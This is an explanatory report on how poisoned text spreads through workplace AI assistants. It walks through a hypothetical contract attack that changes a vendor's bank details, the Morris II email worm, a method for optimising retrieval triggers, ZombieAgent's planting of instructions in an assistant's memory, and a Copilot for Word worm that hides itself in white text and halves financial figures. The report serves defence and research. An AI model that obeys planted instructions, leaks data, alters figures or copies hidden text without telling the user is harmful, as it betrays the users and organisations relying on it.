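# How poisoned text spreads through workplace AI: tickets, vendor contracts and internal documents

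## How a summary carries an outsider's text into an organisation

Companies use AI assistants built on large language models to summarise support tickets, security reports, vendor contracts, emails and internal documents. Staff paste the summaries into other records, which other AI systems read, and some of those systems can edit a database or send a payment. Much of the original text comes from outside the company, and some outsiders have reasons to tamper with it.

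Poisoned input is text that somebody writes to make an AI system act or report wrongly, and places where the system will read it. It can be white lettering on a white page, a comment in a ticket, or an ordinary-looking clause. When the text contains hidden instructions and the AI obeys them, the attack is called an indirect prompt injection, a term that *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced. In a direct prompt injection the attacker types into the AI system, whereas in an indirect one the attacker never uses the system and the person who does is often the one harmed, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its catalogue of attacks on AI.

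Most of the well-documented cases are demonstrations by researchers, but criminals have used the method too. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that Barracuda, an email security company, had found real phishing messages written to manipulate both AI assistants and their users.

### What the model reads

When an employee asks an assistant to summarise a contract, the application combines the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request, the words of the contract and perhaps some of the earlier conversation into one long text. Software splits this text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model predicts the next token from everything before it. The model's own working notes also become part of the same text.

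Markers in the model's input show whether text came from the developer, the user or an outside source. Models learn in training to follow instructions from the first two and to treat text from the third only as information. But this is a learned convention, and nothing in the model's architecture enforces it.

Databases were once vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker typed a database command into, say, the name field of a web form and the database ran it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats a name as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued that language models have no equivalent fix, because inside the model there is only ever the "next token". His example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs.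 A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the tool to approve it, and the model may treat that sentence as an instruction.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some evidence of what goes wrong inside the model. The researchers built a probe, a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whose words the model takes a passage to be. They trained it on identical passages wrapped in different role markers, so that it could learn only the effect of the markers. When they tested it on a short conversation about gardening, the style of the text outweighed its label. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as the model's reasoning at 85% with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when everything was marked as the user's words. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI leak data, the success rate rose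 from 2% where the probe measured the least role confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

So an injection can look ordinary and still work if it sounds like somebody the model normally follows. Ye and colleagues suspect that when current models resist, they mostly recognise attack patterns familiar from training, which would leave them exposed to new phrasings. David C thinks the flaw may never be fully closed, and the security researcher Bruce Schneier and his co-authors wrote in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, on Schneier on Security, that it cannot be fixed in current language models. These are arguments from how the models work, not proofs, and models do resist many crude attempts. But PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from a company that sells AI risk services, records successful attacks on leading models from every provider. A later section covers the measured rates.

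### What retrieval and tools add

The employee in the example chose the contract, but often the AI system selects the documents itself. In retrieval, it searches stored documents and adds the relevant ones to what the model reads, so a poisoned file can sit untouched for months until a question matches it. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, the research paper behind Schneier's essay, that this makes the attack easy to scale, since one poisoned document can reach every user whose application retrieves it.

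Retrieval also draws on records that look internal but contain text written by outsiders. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a demonstration by their company Blue41, which sells security for AI agents. They sent two euro cents to a customer of the bank bunq and put the poisoned text in the payment description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant for an overview of recent transactions, the assistant retrieved the description, and the planted text could turn its answer into a phishing message. The demonstration is relevant to offices because a company's own database has many fields that strangers fill in, such as payment references, ticket subjects and notes on delivery forms.

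An agent is a model that can use tools, for example to search, edit records or send email. A plain summariser that obeys a hidden instruction produces a bad summary, but an agent that obeys one can change records or exfiltrate data, which means moving it out of the organisation without permission.

An indirect prompt injection does not alter the model, whereas poisoning its training data does. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) added harmful documents to models' training data. They found that 250 were enough to make models of every size they tested, up to 13 billion parameters, produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. That attack happens before anyone uses the model, and the flaw stays in it, although further training on clean data can weaken it. An indirect prompt injection takes effect when the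 model reads the text, so deleting the text ends the attack unless a copy has gone elsewhere.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the machine can execute, and choose a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so Tymshare gave it permission to write in a system directory that also held the company's billing file. One customer chose the billing file for the debugging notes. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler had permission to write there.

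The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it used that permission on the customer's behalf. A program tricked into using its legitimate access for someone else is called a confused deputy. Hardy's explanation was that the compiler "serves two masters" and could not keep their authority separate. He proposed replacing bare file names with references that carry their own permission. The customer would hand over a file together with the customer's permission to write to it, and the compiler would not use its own wider permissions.

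That remedy works because the two file names reached the compiler by different routes, one from the customer and one fixed in the code. A language model receives both masters' words in one stream. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises spending less effort on keeping bad text out and more on limiting what the system can do after reading it.

### One contract, four hops

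In a hypothetical case, a manufacturer is about to buy scheduling software from a small vendor. The contract will pass through four hops. A hop is one step in which an AI reads a carrier and produces a new text, record or action. A carrier is any document, message or record that holds a copy of the poisoned text.

1. The procurement department's assistant summarises the contract.
2. A procurement officer pastes the summary into a vendor-risk ticket, and the ticketing system's assistant uses it to fill in the ticket.
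3. A digest tool retrieves the week's tickets and condenses them for the finance department.
4. A finance agent reads the digest, updates supplier records and schedules payments.

In the first version, somebody has hidden a paragraph in the contract's last annex. It tells any AI that reads it to copy the paragraph into whatever the AI writes and, if the AI can edit supplier records, to change the vendor's bank details. The procurement assistant has no access to those records, so it only copies the paragraph, which appears at the end of its summary. The paragraph then passes into the ticket and the digest in the same way. At the fourth hop, it reaches the first system that can change the bank details.

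This chain is fragile because three systems have to copy the paragraph, a fourth has to act on it, and the officer who pastes the summary must not notice anything odd. If each of the four AI steps succeeded half the time, independently of the others, the attack would get past all four about once in sixteen tries. At 90% a step, it would do so about two times in three. But the steps may not be independent. A company that buys all its assistants from one supplier may be running the same model at every step, and wording that works on that model once will probably work again.

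The second version needs no instruction after the first hop, and possibly none at all. The contract falsely states that the manufacturer's security team reviewed the vendor in March and cleared it for payment without a second signature. A careful summary would attribute this claim to the vendor, but the one procurement receives reads, "Security review completed in March; cleared for payment without second signature." The ticketing assistant then marks the review as complete, and the digest lists the vendor among the cleared suppliers. The finance agent has a sensible rule that cleared suppliers get paid on invoice, so it pays the first invoice that arrives.

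In this version, every system from the second hop on works as intended. The digest contains no embedded commands, so a scanner that searches it for them will find nothing.

People do plant text like this in legal papers. Bush and Gray report in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, an alert for their law firm's clients, that a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers in May 2026 for hiding an instruction to the court's AI in a petition. The AI detected the instruction. They add that a competitor or a counterparty could do the same in ordinary correspondence, without being bound by professional rules.

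### Copying, relaying and borrowed access

The poisoned text gains ground in three ways in this example, and different defences apply to each.

In copying, the instruction reproduces itself in the next document. Greshake and colleagues wrote in 2023 that injected prompts could spread like computer worms through assistants that both read and send email. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), a post by Håkon Måløy on the blog En Klype Salt, documents an experiment in which hidden instructions spread through Word files, described in its own section below. The disadvantage for the attacker is that every carrier must contain some form of the instruction, so a defender who knows what to look for can search for it.

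Relaying means that a later system repeats a false statement as fact. It often requires no attack on the model, because models drop attributions without being prompted to. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM about a collection of up to 300 news articles, court papers and studies on the TikTok ban. Twelve of the 40 answers contained something the documents did not support. The tools seldom invented names or figures. More often they presented one person's view as fact, for example by stating a senator's opinion at a hearing as an undisputed claim about TikTok's dangers. The sample is small, one researcher did all the coding, and the tools date from the summer of 2025, so the rate means little today. The type of error matters more here, because the second version of the contract attack relies on it.

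An attacker can also cause the error deliberately. Forcepoint, which sells data-security software, hid text in an email and had an AI summarise the message ten times. All ten summaries gave a false sum of €46,200 and left out the real contact person and deadline. Ten summaries of the clean email contained neither mistake. The false summaries gave their reader no sign of tampering. The company's researcher told ReversingLabs, another security vendor, that the attack succeeds reliably in production conditions. That claim is too strong, because the test covered only one summariser with no protections around it.

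In *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) propose a reason why later systems accept such statements. They argue that many agent frameworks record whatever a tool returns as an observation. A database lookup does report the state of something, but another language model's output is only a claim, and it arrives through the same channel and gets the same standing. They use "semantic laundering" to mean that a weakly supported claim becomes trusted by crossing a trusted interface, though nobody has checked it. They also hold that a better model cannot solve the problem, since better prose adds no new evidence. The paper is conceptual, with no measurements, and this last point seems too strict. A model that reliably kept the words "the vendor states" would protect the finance department quite well, although it would not guarantee protection.

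Borrowed access means that the attacker benefits from the reader's permissions. The vendor cannot edit the manufacturer's supplier records or release its money, but the finance agent can do both. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy. The second version of the contract attack is closer to his story than the first, because both work without a rogue command. The Tymshare customer supplied a file name in the proper field, and the compiler processed it according to its own rules.

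### How the source gets lost

Summarising removes most of what a wary reader would use to judge a claim. Text hidden in white on a white page appears in the summary as ordinary text. When a procurement officer pastes the summary into a ticket, the ticket shows the officer's name rather than the vendor's. People also ask for a summary so they don't have to open the sixty-page original. Greshake and colleagues warned that users would trust the confident tone of these systems, especially when the output is hard to check, as with long documents.

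A summary also changes the setting in which employees read an outsider's text. Underhill (2026), in *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface*, describes a demonstration by researchers at the security company Permiso, in which wording in an outsider's email made Microsoft Copilot's summary display a false security alert. Employees have learned to distrust a warning in a stranger's email, but they may trust the same warning when it appears in their employer's own software.

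*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a 2026 survey, uses the term "provenance loss" for the general problem, in which a claim survives intact but the information about who made it disappears. Later components then cannot tell outside data from the company's authorised policy. Checking the wording afterwards does not help, because the wording never contained the missing information. Citations help at the first hop. In the TikTok test, NotebookLM, which cites its sources, made unsupported statements in 13% of its answers, against 40% for each of the other two. By the third hop, though, a citation in the digest would lead to a ticket that the company's own staff filed.

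### Blast radius

The blast radius of an attack is everything an attacker can read, change or reach once the system has acted on one input. David C estimates it by assuming the worst that could happen if the attacker had the system's tools. Brodt and colleagues point out that SQL injection usually stays within one database, whereas a prompt injection extends as far as the application's permissions.

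By that measure the procurement assistant looks harmless. It only reads contracts and writes summaries, so it would probably pass a security review that examined it alone. The finance agent would pass too, since it never opens a document from outside the company. The danger is that a summary can carry text from a contract to the finance agent, and a review of either system alone would not cover that path. A summariser's blast radius has to include whatever acts on its summaries, whether directly or through other systems.

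David C also passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the finance agent could not release any money on the vendor's instructions. To apply the rule, the agent would need to know who the text came from, but it is reading a summary from its own company's ticketing system. Origin labels, machine-readable marks that record where a piece of text came from and how far to trust it, are meant to preserve this information. A later section examines how well they work.

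## Morris II: a self-copying message among AI email assistants

The contract in the previous section is hypothetical, but by March 2024 researchers had built a working laboratory example of an instruction that copies itself from one AI's output to the next. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) described an email that made AI email assistants repeat its instructions in the messages they wrote, along with private data from the user's mailbox. The researchers called it Morris II, after the Morris worm that spread across the early internet in 1988. A worm is malicious software that copies itself to new machines, often without anybody clicking on anything. Morris II is only a few English sentences in an email, which the victims' own AI systems copy into new messages.

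### From one mailbox to the next

The assistants in the experiment save every email their users send or receive. To draft a reply, an assistant retrieves the stored emails that most resemble the incoming one. It measures resemblance with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists.

The poisoned email opens with some harmless text. A role-play passage follows, meant to override the model's usual rules (a jailbreak), then an instruction to copy the passage into the output, and a malicious task. The attack needs five things to happen:

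1. **Storage.** The attacker emails an employee, and her assistant saves the message. The assistant must save strangers' mail automatically.
2. **Retrieval.** Later a colleague writes to her, and the assistant looks for related mail. The poisoned email must rank among the closest matches.
3. **Obedience.** The model must follow the instructions in the poisoned email rather than treat them as background.
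4. **Copying.** The model writes a normal reply and adds the instructions and the private data. The copy must be good enough to work on the next model.
5. **Sending.** The reply goes to the colleague, whose assistant saves it. Nobody may delete the additions first, and the colleague must use a similar assistant.

After sending the first email, the attacker has nothing more to do and cannot control where the replies go, because the application addresses them. The stolen data therefore reaches the victim's correspondents rather than the attacker, so the researchers say the purpose of the theft is embarrassment. An attacker could presumably collect some of the data by emailing an infected user again and waiting for the reply.

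The 2024 paper also includes a variant that works without retrieval. The researchers altered the picture in a Black Friday advertisement so that LLaVA, an open model that reads images, labelled the email "forward" instead of "spam", and their test application then forwarded it. Altering the picture this way required full access to the model's internals, which an attacker would not have for most commercial assistants.

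### How often it worked

The first test of the text version used 50 real emails from one researcher's university account, with GPT-4 and Gemini Pro as the models. The assistant answered 25 of the emails in turn, and the researchers varied how many stored emails it retrieved each time, from 5 to 50.

As the assistant retrieved more emails, it became more likely to pick up the poisoned one, but Gemini Pro became less likely to follow the instructions in it. At 5 to 15 emails, the assistant retrieved the poisoned one only 5–10% of the time, but Gemini then always copied it and leaked data. At 20 to 30, retrieval rose to 20–60% and Gemini's compliance fell to 40–80%. At 35 to 50, the assistant retrieved the poisoned email at least 65% of the time, but Gemini followed its instructions in at most 30% of cases. The worm spread fastest when the assistant retrieved 20 to 30 emails, about once in every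 two to five emails received.

A January 2025 revision of the paper reported a larger test. Cohen and colleagues built mailboxes for 20 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, each containing 100 of the employee's real emails plus the poisoned one. In 3,000 trials, Gemini 1.5 Flash answered emails, expanded short drafts or wrote new messages from a subject line. When the assistant retrieved 20 emails, the full sequence of retrieval, copying and leaking succeeded in about 20% of replies and expanded drafts, and less often in new messages. The researchers concluded that the worm would reach a new user with every fifth email.

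That figure is probably high largely because the mailboxes were small. An assistant that picked 20 emails out of 100 at random would include the poisoned one 20% of the time, so the worm was retrieved about as often as chance would predict. Other results in the paper also suggest this. When the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it found a poisoned email that opened with Wikipedia's description of Enron 77.1% of the time, but one that opened with friendly congratulations only 19.5% of the time, far worse than chance. In a real mailbox with thousands of messages, 20 emails would be a tiny share, and the poisoned one would compete with many more emails for retrieval.

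Models copied the worm reliably once it was in their input. The researchers passed it along 50 random chains of 20 employees, placing it in the model's input at every hop so that retrieval could not fail. Gemini 1.5 Flash copied the instructions and leaked data more than 90% of the time up to the 11th hop, whether it read 10 emails or 100. By the 20th hop, the rate was 40–80%, depending on the number of emails. With 10 emails, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate stayed near 100% for all 20 hops, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell to 64%.

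The scoring counted a copy only if it was word for word, but counted data theft as successful if even one item leaked. Some of the stolen data was also false. In a separate test, when given ten emails, Gemini 1.5 Flash listed email addresses of which 26% did not appear in those emails, often because it had constructed them from people's names. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, and a later section covers how often current models follow such instructions and how to calculate the spread.

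### What the researchers simulated

No infected email went to a real person. The researchers wrote the email application themselves and passed each output to the next simulated employee, and nobody read the drafts before they were passed on. A real user might well notice a block of strange instructions and a list of colleagues' phone numbers at the bottom of a reply. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that an attacker could hide the instructions with invisible characters but the leaked data would remain visible.

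They also call the attack "zero-click", which can mislead. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the term means only that the recipient doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. The application still has to save, retrieve and process the message. On that reading, the experiment shows that such a worm is feasible, but not that one has spread through public email.

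The peer-reviewed version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2025), renames the worm RAGworm and says each infected assistant would infect 20 others within one to three days, depending on how much email people send. The project's code page also lists a complete demonstration on Gemini Workspace, Google's commercial office assistant. So the method can work on software the researchers did not build, but one demonstration does not show how often it would succeed.

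### A detector for copied text

A worm of this kind has to copy its own text into new emails, so the researchers built a program, the Virtual Donkey, that detects the copying. It compares each draft with every email the model has just read, using three standard measures of text overlap. A small classifier then checks whether the overlap looks like a worm and, if so, warns the user before the draft is sent. The program needs no second call to a language model, so it is fast and uses little compute.

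The paper's headline result is that the detector caught every worm and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of clean drafts, or about one in 66. That test used the same worm and the same kind of email as the training data. The researchers then tried it on unfamiliar material:

| Test material | Worms caught, default setting | False alarms, default setting | False alarms when set to catch every worm |
|---|---|---|---|
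| Same worm, Enron mail | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| New task: write like a cowboy | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| New task: add a phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| New task: advertise a shop | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| New jailbreak wordings | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Same worm, Hillary Clinton's mail | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

At its default setting, the detector works well on new attacks but misses a few, and tuning it to miss none makes it useless in most cases. In the last row, even the default setting flags about one clean draft in eight. That result is the most worrying for a company, because its own mail will also differ from Enron's.

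The researchers did not test attackers who know about the detector and try to evade it, for example by having the model reword the instructions at each hop. The method would miss the relayed false statement in the second version of the contract attack, because a summary can rephrase a claim with little overlap with the original. Cohen and colleagues report that a later version, DonkeyRail, has a false-alarm rate of 1.7% and adds at most 38 milliseconds per draft.

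### Getting the message retrieved

Morris II depended on retrieval, and a poisoned email in a large collection might never surface. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested this on 11 standard document collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents. They planted one malicious text per question and found that, without special preparation, it never appeared among the top five results.

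Their solution splits the planted text in two. The attack fragment holds the instructions, and a short trigger fragment in front of it exists only to get the whole text retrieved. If *q* is the question the attacker expects, *a* the attack fragment, *x* the trigger and *E* the embedding model, the attacker looks for the *x* that maximises

sim(*E*(*q*), *E*(*x* + *a*)),

the similarity between the question's list of numbers and that of the planted text. The search starts with random strings of about ten tokens. It scores them, keeps the best fifth, makes the tokens in those strings more likely in the next round, and repeats this 30 times. It needs only ordinary paid access to the embedding model and no view of the stored documents. On OpenAI's service, a trigger for one question cost 21 cents.

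On seven of the collections, triggers of five to ten tokens brought the planted text into the top five almost every time. Two harder collections needed about 15 tokens to reach rates typically above 80%. The size of the collection made no visible difference. Having many documents closely related to the question protected a collection, because the planted text had to outrank them.

The researchers then tested the whole attack on a system of several cooperating GPT-4o agents. When a user asked for a summary of emails on a common business topic, a single poisoned email made the system steal SSH keys, which are credentials for logging in to remote computers, in about 80% of trials.

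This means a large mailbox offers much less protection than it seemed to, but the attacker still has to guess well, because each trigger targets one question and works best on the embedding model used to build it. Triggers built on a small Qwen model succeeded only 10% of the time against OpenAI's, although those built on OpenAI's averaged 74% across the models tested. A worm that relied on a trigger would also have to copy it into each new email. In Morris II, the model copied the instructions but not the opening paragraph that had helped the first email get retrieved.

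### Promptware and ZombieAgent

A later survey by Brodt and colleagues, including Nassi, places Morris II in a longer history. It uses "promptware" for malicious prompts that behave like malware, and it divides an attack into seven stages. An attack gets text in front of the model (initial access) and overcomes the model's training to refuse (privilege escalation). It may also explore the files and tools within reach (reconnaissance), survive beyond one session (persistence), fetch new instructions from the attacker over the internet (command and control), and spread to other users or programs (lateral movement). Finally, it does the damage (actions on objective). An attack can skip stages. Morris II was the first to cover five, lacking only reconnaissance and command and control.

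The survey lists 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026, including both research demonstrations and real incidents. None of the three cases from 2023 involved lateral movement, compared with three of twelve in 2024 and eight of twenty-one after that. The cases were chosen for their prominence, so the rise shows what attackers and researchers have learned to do but is weak evidence of how often companies suffer such attacks. The paper also gives three different counts of cases that reached four or more stages: 21 in the abstract, 15 in the introduction and 22 in a summary table.

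Eight of the cases concern enterprise tools. Three involve Microsoft's Copilot products, and the others involve Slack AI, Salesforce Agentforce, Google Gemini, ChatGPT and Notion AI. All but the Notion AI case persisted, but in five of those seven, persistence means only that the poisoned text stayed in a message, document or record until the assistant retrieved it, as in Morris II. One of the Copilot attacks lasted for a single session. The survey classifies only the ChatGPT case, ZombieAgent, as self-copying.

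Radware, which sells cybersecurity products, demonstrated an attack called *ZombieAgent* on ChatGPT accounts connected to services such as Gmail, Outlook and Google Drive. Hidden instructions in an email or file altered the long-term memory ChatGPT keeps for a user, as SecurityWeek reported, and the attacker could then collect every later conversation. Radware also demonstrated a way to spread the attack to further victims. According to Mitchell (2026), in *'ZombieAgent' flaw exposes blind spots in ChatGPT AI*, Radware said the attack could move between organisations without any user's involvement. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, about three weeks before Radware published its findings, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.

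Radware has a commercial reason to emphasize the spread, and a demonstration cannot show how far the attack would have gone. For defenders, the use of memory matters more than the spread. ChatGPT's saved memories feed into every new conversation, so an instruction planted there does not have to be retrieved first. Deleting the original email would not remove the instruction from memory.

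## Copilot for Word: hidden instructions that copy themselves between documents

Cohen and colleagues tested Morris II on an email application they had written. In July 2026 Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, demonstrated the same kind of copying in Microsoft Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs, which many offices already use. He described on his blog, En Klype Salt, how a passage hidden in a Word document made Copilot change the figures in a new report and copy the passage into it. The copied passage could then do the same to the next document somebody drafted from that report.

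Måløy credits Morris II as the earlier example. He believes his is among the first public demonstrations of a worm that spreads through documents in the normal use of a mainstream commercial office suite. It was one researcher's demonstration, and nobody has reported such an attack on a real organisation. But many people could be exposed. Microsoft has more than 30 million paid Copilot seats, according to The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers*, although not all of those users draft documents in Word.

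### One market analysis, two reports

Måløy illustrates the attack with two colleagues and a financial report:

1. An employee downloads a market analysis from a website she trusts. Somebody has broken into the site, and the file contains hidden instructions.
2. She gives the analysis to Copilot as source material and asks for a draft of her report. Copilot alters the company's own figures in the draft and adds the hidden instructions to it.
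3. She saves the report and shares it with her department.
4. A colleague uses her report as source material for his own. Copilot follows the instructions again, alters his report and copies them into that one too.

After the second step, the employee could delete the market analysis and the website's owners could remove their copy, but her report would still contain the instructions. Måløy found that the chain kept working without the original file, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*.

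The hidden passage in his test contained two instructions, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*. The first was to halve every financial figure in a quarterly report. The second was to copy the passage into the new document and hide it there, which was presented as routine source tracking and a way to keep the page readable. Copilot followed both without telling the user. This fits what Ye and colleagues found about role confusion, since a request that sounds like ordinary office work has little in common with the attacks that models learn to recognise in training.

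Halving every figure is a clear demonstration but a poor long-term attack. If the company's true revenue were €8 million, the first report would put it at €4 million. A second report based on the first could put it at €2 million, because Copilot would halve the figures again. Somebody in the finance department would probably notice. A change to one figure that few people know by heart could survive much longer.

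### Why the reader sees a blank space

The instructions are in white eight-point type on a white page, so a human reader sees only blank space. Copilot strips formatting such as colour and size before it passes the document's words to the language model. The model therefore receives the white sentences in the same form as the black ones, with nothing to indicate that a reader can't see them.

Copilot can format the text it writes, so it can follow an instruction to make the copied passage white. The passage is then as hard to see in the new report as it was in the old one.

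Måløy withheld the exact wording. According to Malwarebytes' *Hidden prompt turns Microsoft Copilot into an AI worm* (2026), he wrote the passage in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange structured data. The JSON format may have helped the passage pass for technical information about the document, but he has published no comparison with the same instructions in plain prose.

### What triggers the attack

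The white text does nothing until the file containing it enters Copilot's working context, which is the text available to the model during a task. Måløy did not show that receiving, previewing or opening an infected file was enough to activate the instructions. *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents*, Smith's article for the anti-malware company Gridinsoft, stresses this limit.

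A user can attach the infected file to a request, as the employee did with the market analysis. Copilot can also find the file itself through Work IQ, a mode in which it searches the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage, for relevant material. When Copilot finds the file this way, the user may not have thought of it at all.

The worm spreads further only when another person drafts or edits something with Copilot while an infected file is in Copilot's context. It therefore spreads only as fast as staff reuse one another's documents. If staff use each quarterly report as the model for the next, one infected report could pass the instructions on for years.

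Automatic selection may also be more likely to pick these infected documents than it was to pick copies of Morris II, which lost the opening that had helped the first email get retrieved. An infected financial report still contains real financial information, so a search for material on the company's finances may well select it. How often Work IQ would select such a report is unknown.

Older Word viruses mostly used macros, small programs stored inside a document, which antivirus software looks for. Måløy's file contains no program, only sentences that Copilot, a feature the company has paid for, acts on. Smith warns that a clean malware scan therefore doesn't show whether the text is safe to give to an AI assistant. The attacker needs a way to get the document to the victim, but doesn't need access to anyone's Microsoft account.

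### Two mitigations in 144 days

Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Måløy extended the period twice, to 144 days. The dates below come from his timeline, and the last also draws on TechRadar's account.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy sent Microsoft his prompts, videos and instructions for repeating the attack |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirmed the behaviour and began work on a mitigation |
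| 3 April | Microsoft released "Edit with Copilot", a new editing experience in Word |
| 9 April | Måløy found that his original wording no longer worked, but that a new prompt, which manipulated financial figures, did |
| 10 April | Microsoft opened a second case |
| 8 June | Microsoft asked him to move publication to 15 July |
| 14 July | Microsoft upgraded the underlying model to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
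| 15 July | Måløy repeated the attack, including the copying, on the newer GPT-5.6 |
| 28 July | He published after giving Microsoft two more weeks, with the attack still working |

The new editing experience stopped the prompt that Måløy had first reported, but he had a different prompt, with a different task, working on the day he confirmed the fix. That is a weak result for a mitigation, because an attacker can also rewrite a prompt without telling Microsoft.

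The model upgrade is harder to judge because Måløy has published no success rates. His result shows only that the newer model did not resist every time. GPT-5.5 may have resisted more attempts than its predecessor, and GPT-5.6 more still. A lower success rate would spare many companies if an attacker sent the same file to thousands of them, but it would help much less against an attacker who targets one company and can keep trying new wordings.

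Microsoft told The Register, a technology news site, "We have addressed the findings reported by the researcher." Måløy reported that the attack still worked with every current mitigation in place. Both statements can be true if Microsoft meant the particular prompts he had submitted, and Smith also describes the mitigations as addressing those prompts. But a customer who read only Microsoft's statement would reasonably conclude that the problem was fixed.

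Microsoft added that it uses, and keeps strengthening, several layers of safeguards to block malicious instructions and keep Copilot on the user's task. It gave no date for a complete fix. Neither Microsoft nor Måløy appears to have announced a complete fix or a new test since. Microsoft changes Copilot and its models often, so the July result may no longer describe the current product exactly.

The evidence is stronger for the first version of the attack than for the later ones. Microsoft confirmed the March report, but the July results on GPT-5.6 rest on Måløy's account, and other researchers cannot repeat his exact test because he withheld the wording. He said that companies cannot protect themselves from a risk they have not heard of, and that he could describe the method without giving anyone a working prompt. That seems a sensible compromise for a flaw without a fix. But the most useful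 number, the success rate for each hop between documents, is missing, so nobody can say whether an infected report would typically produce ten more or none.

### Can a filter catch it?

Måløy thinks the problem extends beyond any single prompt, because a model has to read a document to decide whether it contains an attack, and by then the attacker's words are already affecting the decision. In his words, "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection." A second model that checks documents before they reach the first would have the same problem, because it reads the same words. He also argues that a checker able to recognise a sophisticated attack would have to be about as capable as the model it protects.

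Microsoft has accepted part of this, writing in June that "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary". The Next Web quoted that remark alongside the Word findings.

Måløy's argument is convincing against claims that a filter can catch everything, but less convincing against filters in general. A checking model that can only mark a file as safe or unsafe cannot change a financial report, however badly an attacker confuses it. The attacker would also need one text that fools both models, which should be harder than fooling one.

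For white text, the checker can be an ordinary program instead of a language model. It can compare the colour of each word with the colour of the page and hold back any word that a person could not see. A similar program could search Copilot's output for invisible passages that also appear in the source file. Cohen and colleagues' detector for Morris II was similar but compared whole texts. Comparing whole texts would probably cause many false alarms in Word, where a report may legitimately quote its sources at length. A search limited to invisible text should cause far fewer.

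Such programs would make this version of the attack harder, but they would not stop every attack of this kind. An attacker can hide text in other ways, or leave it visible in an appendix that nobody reads. The false security clearance in the contract example was also visible.

### The earlier findings on memory and email

The Word experiment is the third part of Måløy's series on Copilot. Microsoft was able to do more about the first two findings.

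The first, which he disclosed in June 2026, involved Copilot's long-term memory. Microsoft (2026) had already warned, in a February post on AI recommendation poisoning, that outsiders could plant instructions or false facts there. Måløy showed that when a user asked Copilot to summarise a malicious web page, Copilot could save an unwanted memory, which then persisted across web and work sessions until the user deleted it. In a June post on guarding AI memory, Microsoft (2026) added that such attacks often meet weaker defences and are harder to investigate, because they take effect outside the setting where they began.

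Microsoft fixed the memory flaw for every customer organisation, and customers did not have to do anything.

The second finding concerned Outlook, Microsoft's email program. Måløy showed three things that hidden instructions in an outsider's email could do:

- change the times of appointments in Copilot's daily summary
- put internal material into a reply addressed to the attacker
- make Copilot report that the organisation was under cyberattack

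For the false alarm, he put a forged tool result in the email, which is text made to look like output from a program Copilot had used. The trick exploits the trust in tool results that Romanchuk and Bondar criticise. The reply to the attacker is a form of data theft, which is also possible through EchoLeak, the Copilot email flaw that a later section examines.

Microsoft published its advisory on the Outlook flaw, *CVE-2026-55145 Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability* (Microsoft Security Response Center, 2026), on 14 July. It credits Måløy, rates the severity at 6.3 out of 10 and records no known exploitation. It classes the flaw as tampering, but rates the possible harm to confidentiality as high and to the accuracy of data as low. The second rating seems too low for an office that relies on the daily summary. The advisory also files the flaw under command injection, a category for programs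 that fail to neutralise special characters in a command. The category fits loosely, as David C's comparison with SQL injection suggests, because a sentence in an email contains no special character to remove.

The Outlook fix works only if a company has turned on external sender tagging, which marks mail from outside the organisation. Microsoft's software uses these tags to identify which messages to isolate and process safely before Copilot receives them. An administrator has to turn the tagging on with a command in Exchange Online, which handles the company's mail, so companies that overlook the advisory may remain exposed.

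That remedy would be hard to apply in Word. A mail system can tell whether an email's sender address belongs to the company. Windows tags many files downloaded from the internet, so the market analysis might be tagged too. But the report drafted from it is a new file that an employee created on a company computer. At the second hop, a check for outside documents would correctly classify the report as internal.

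### Checking files by hand

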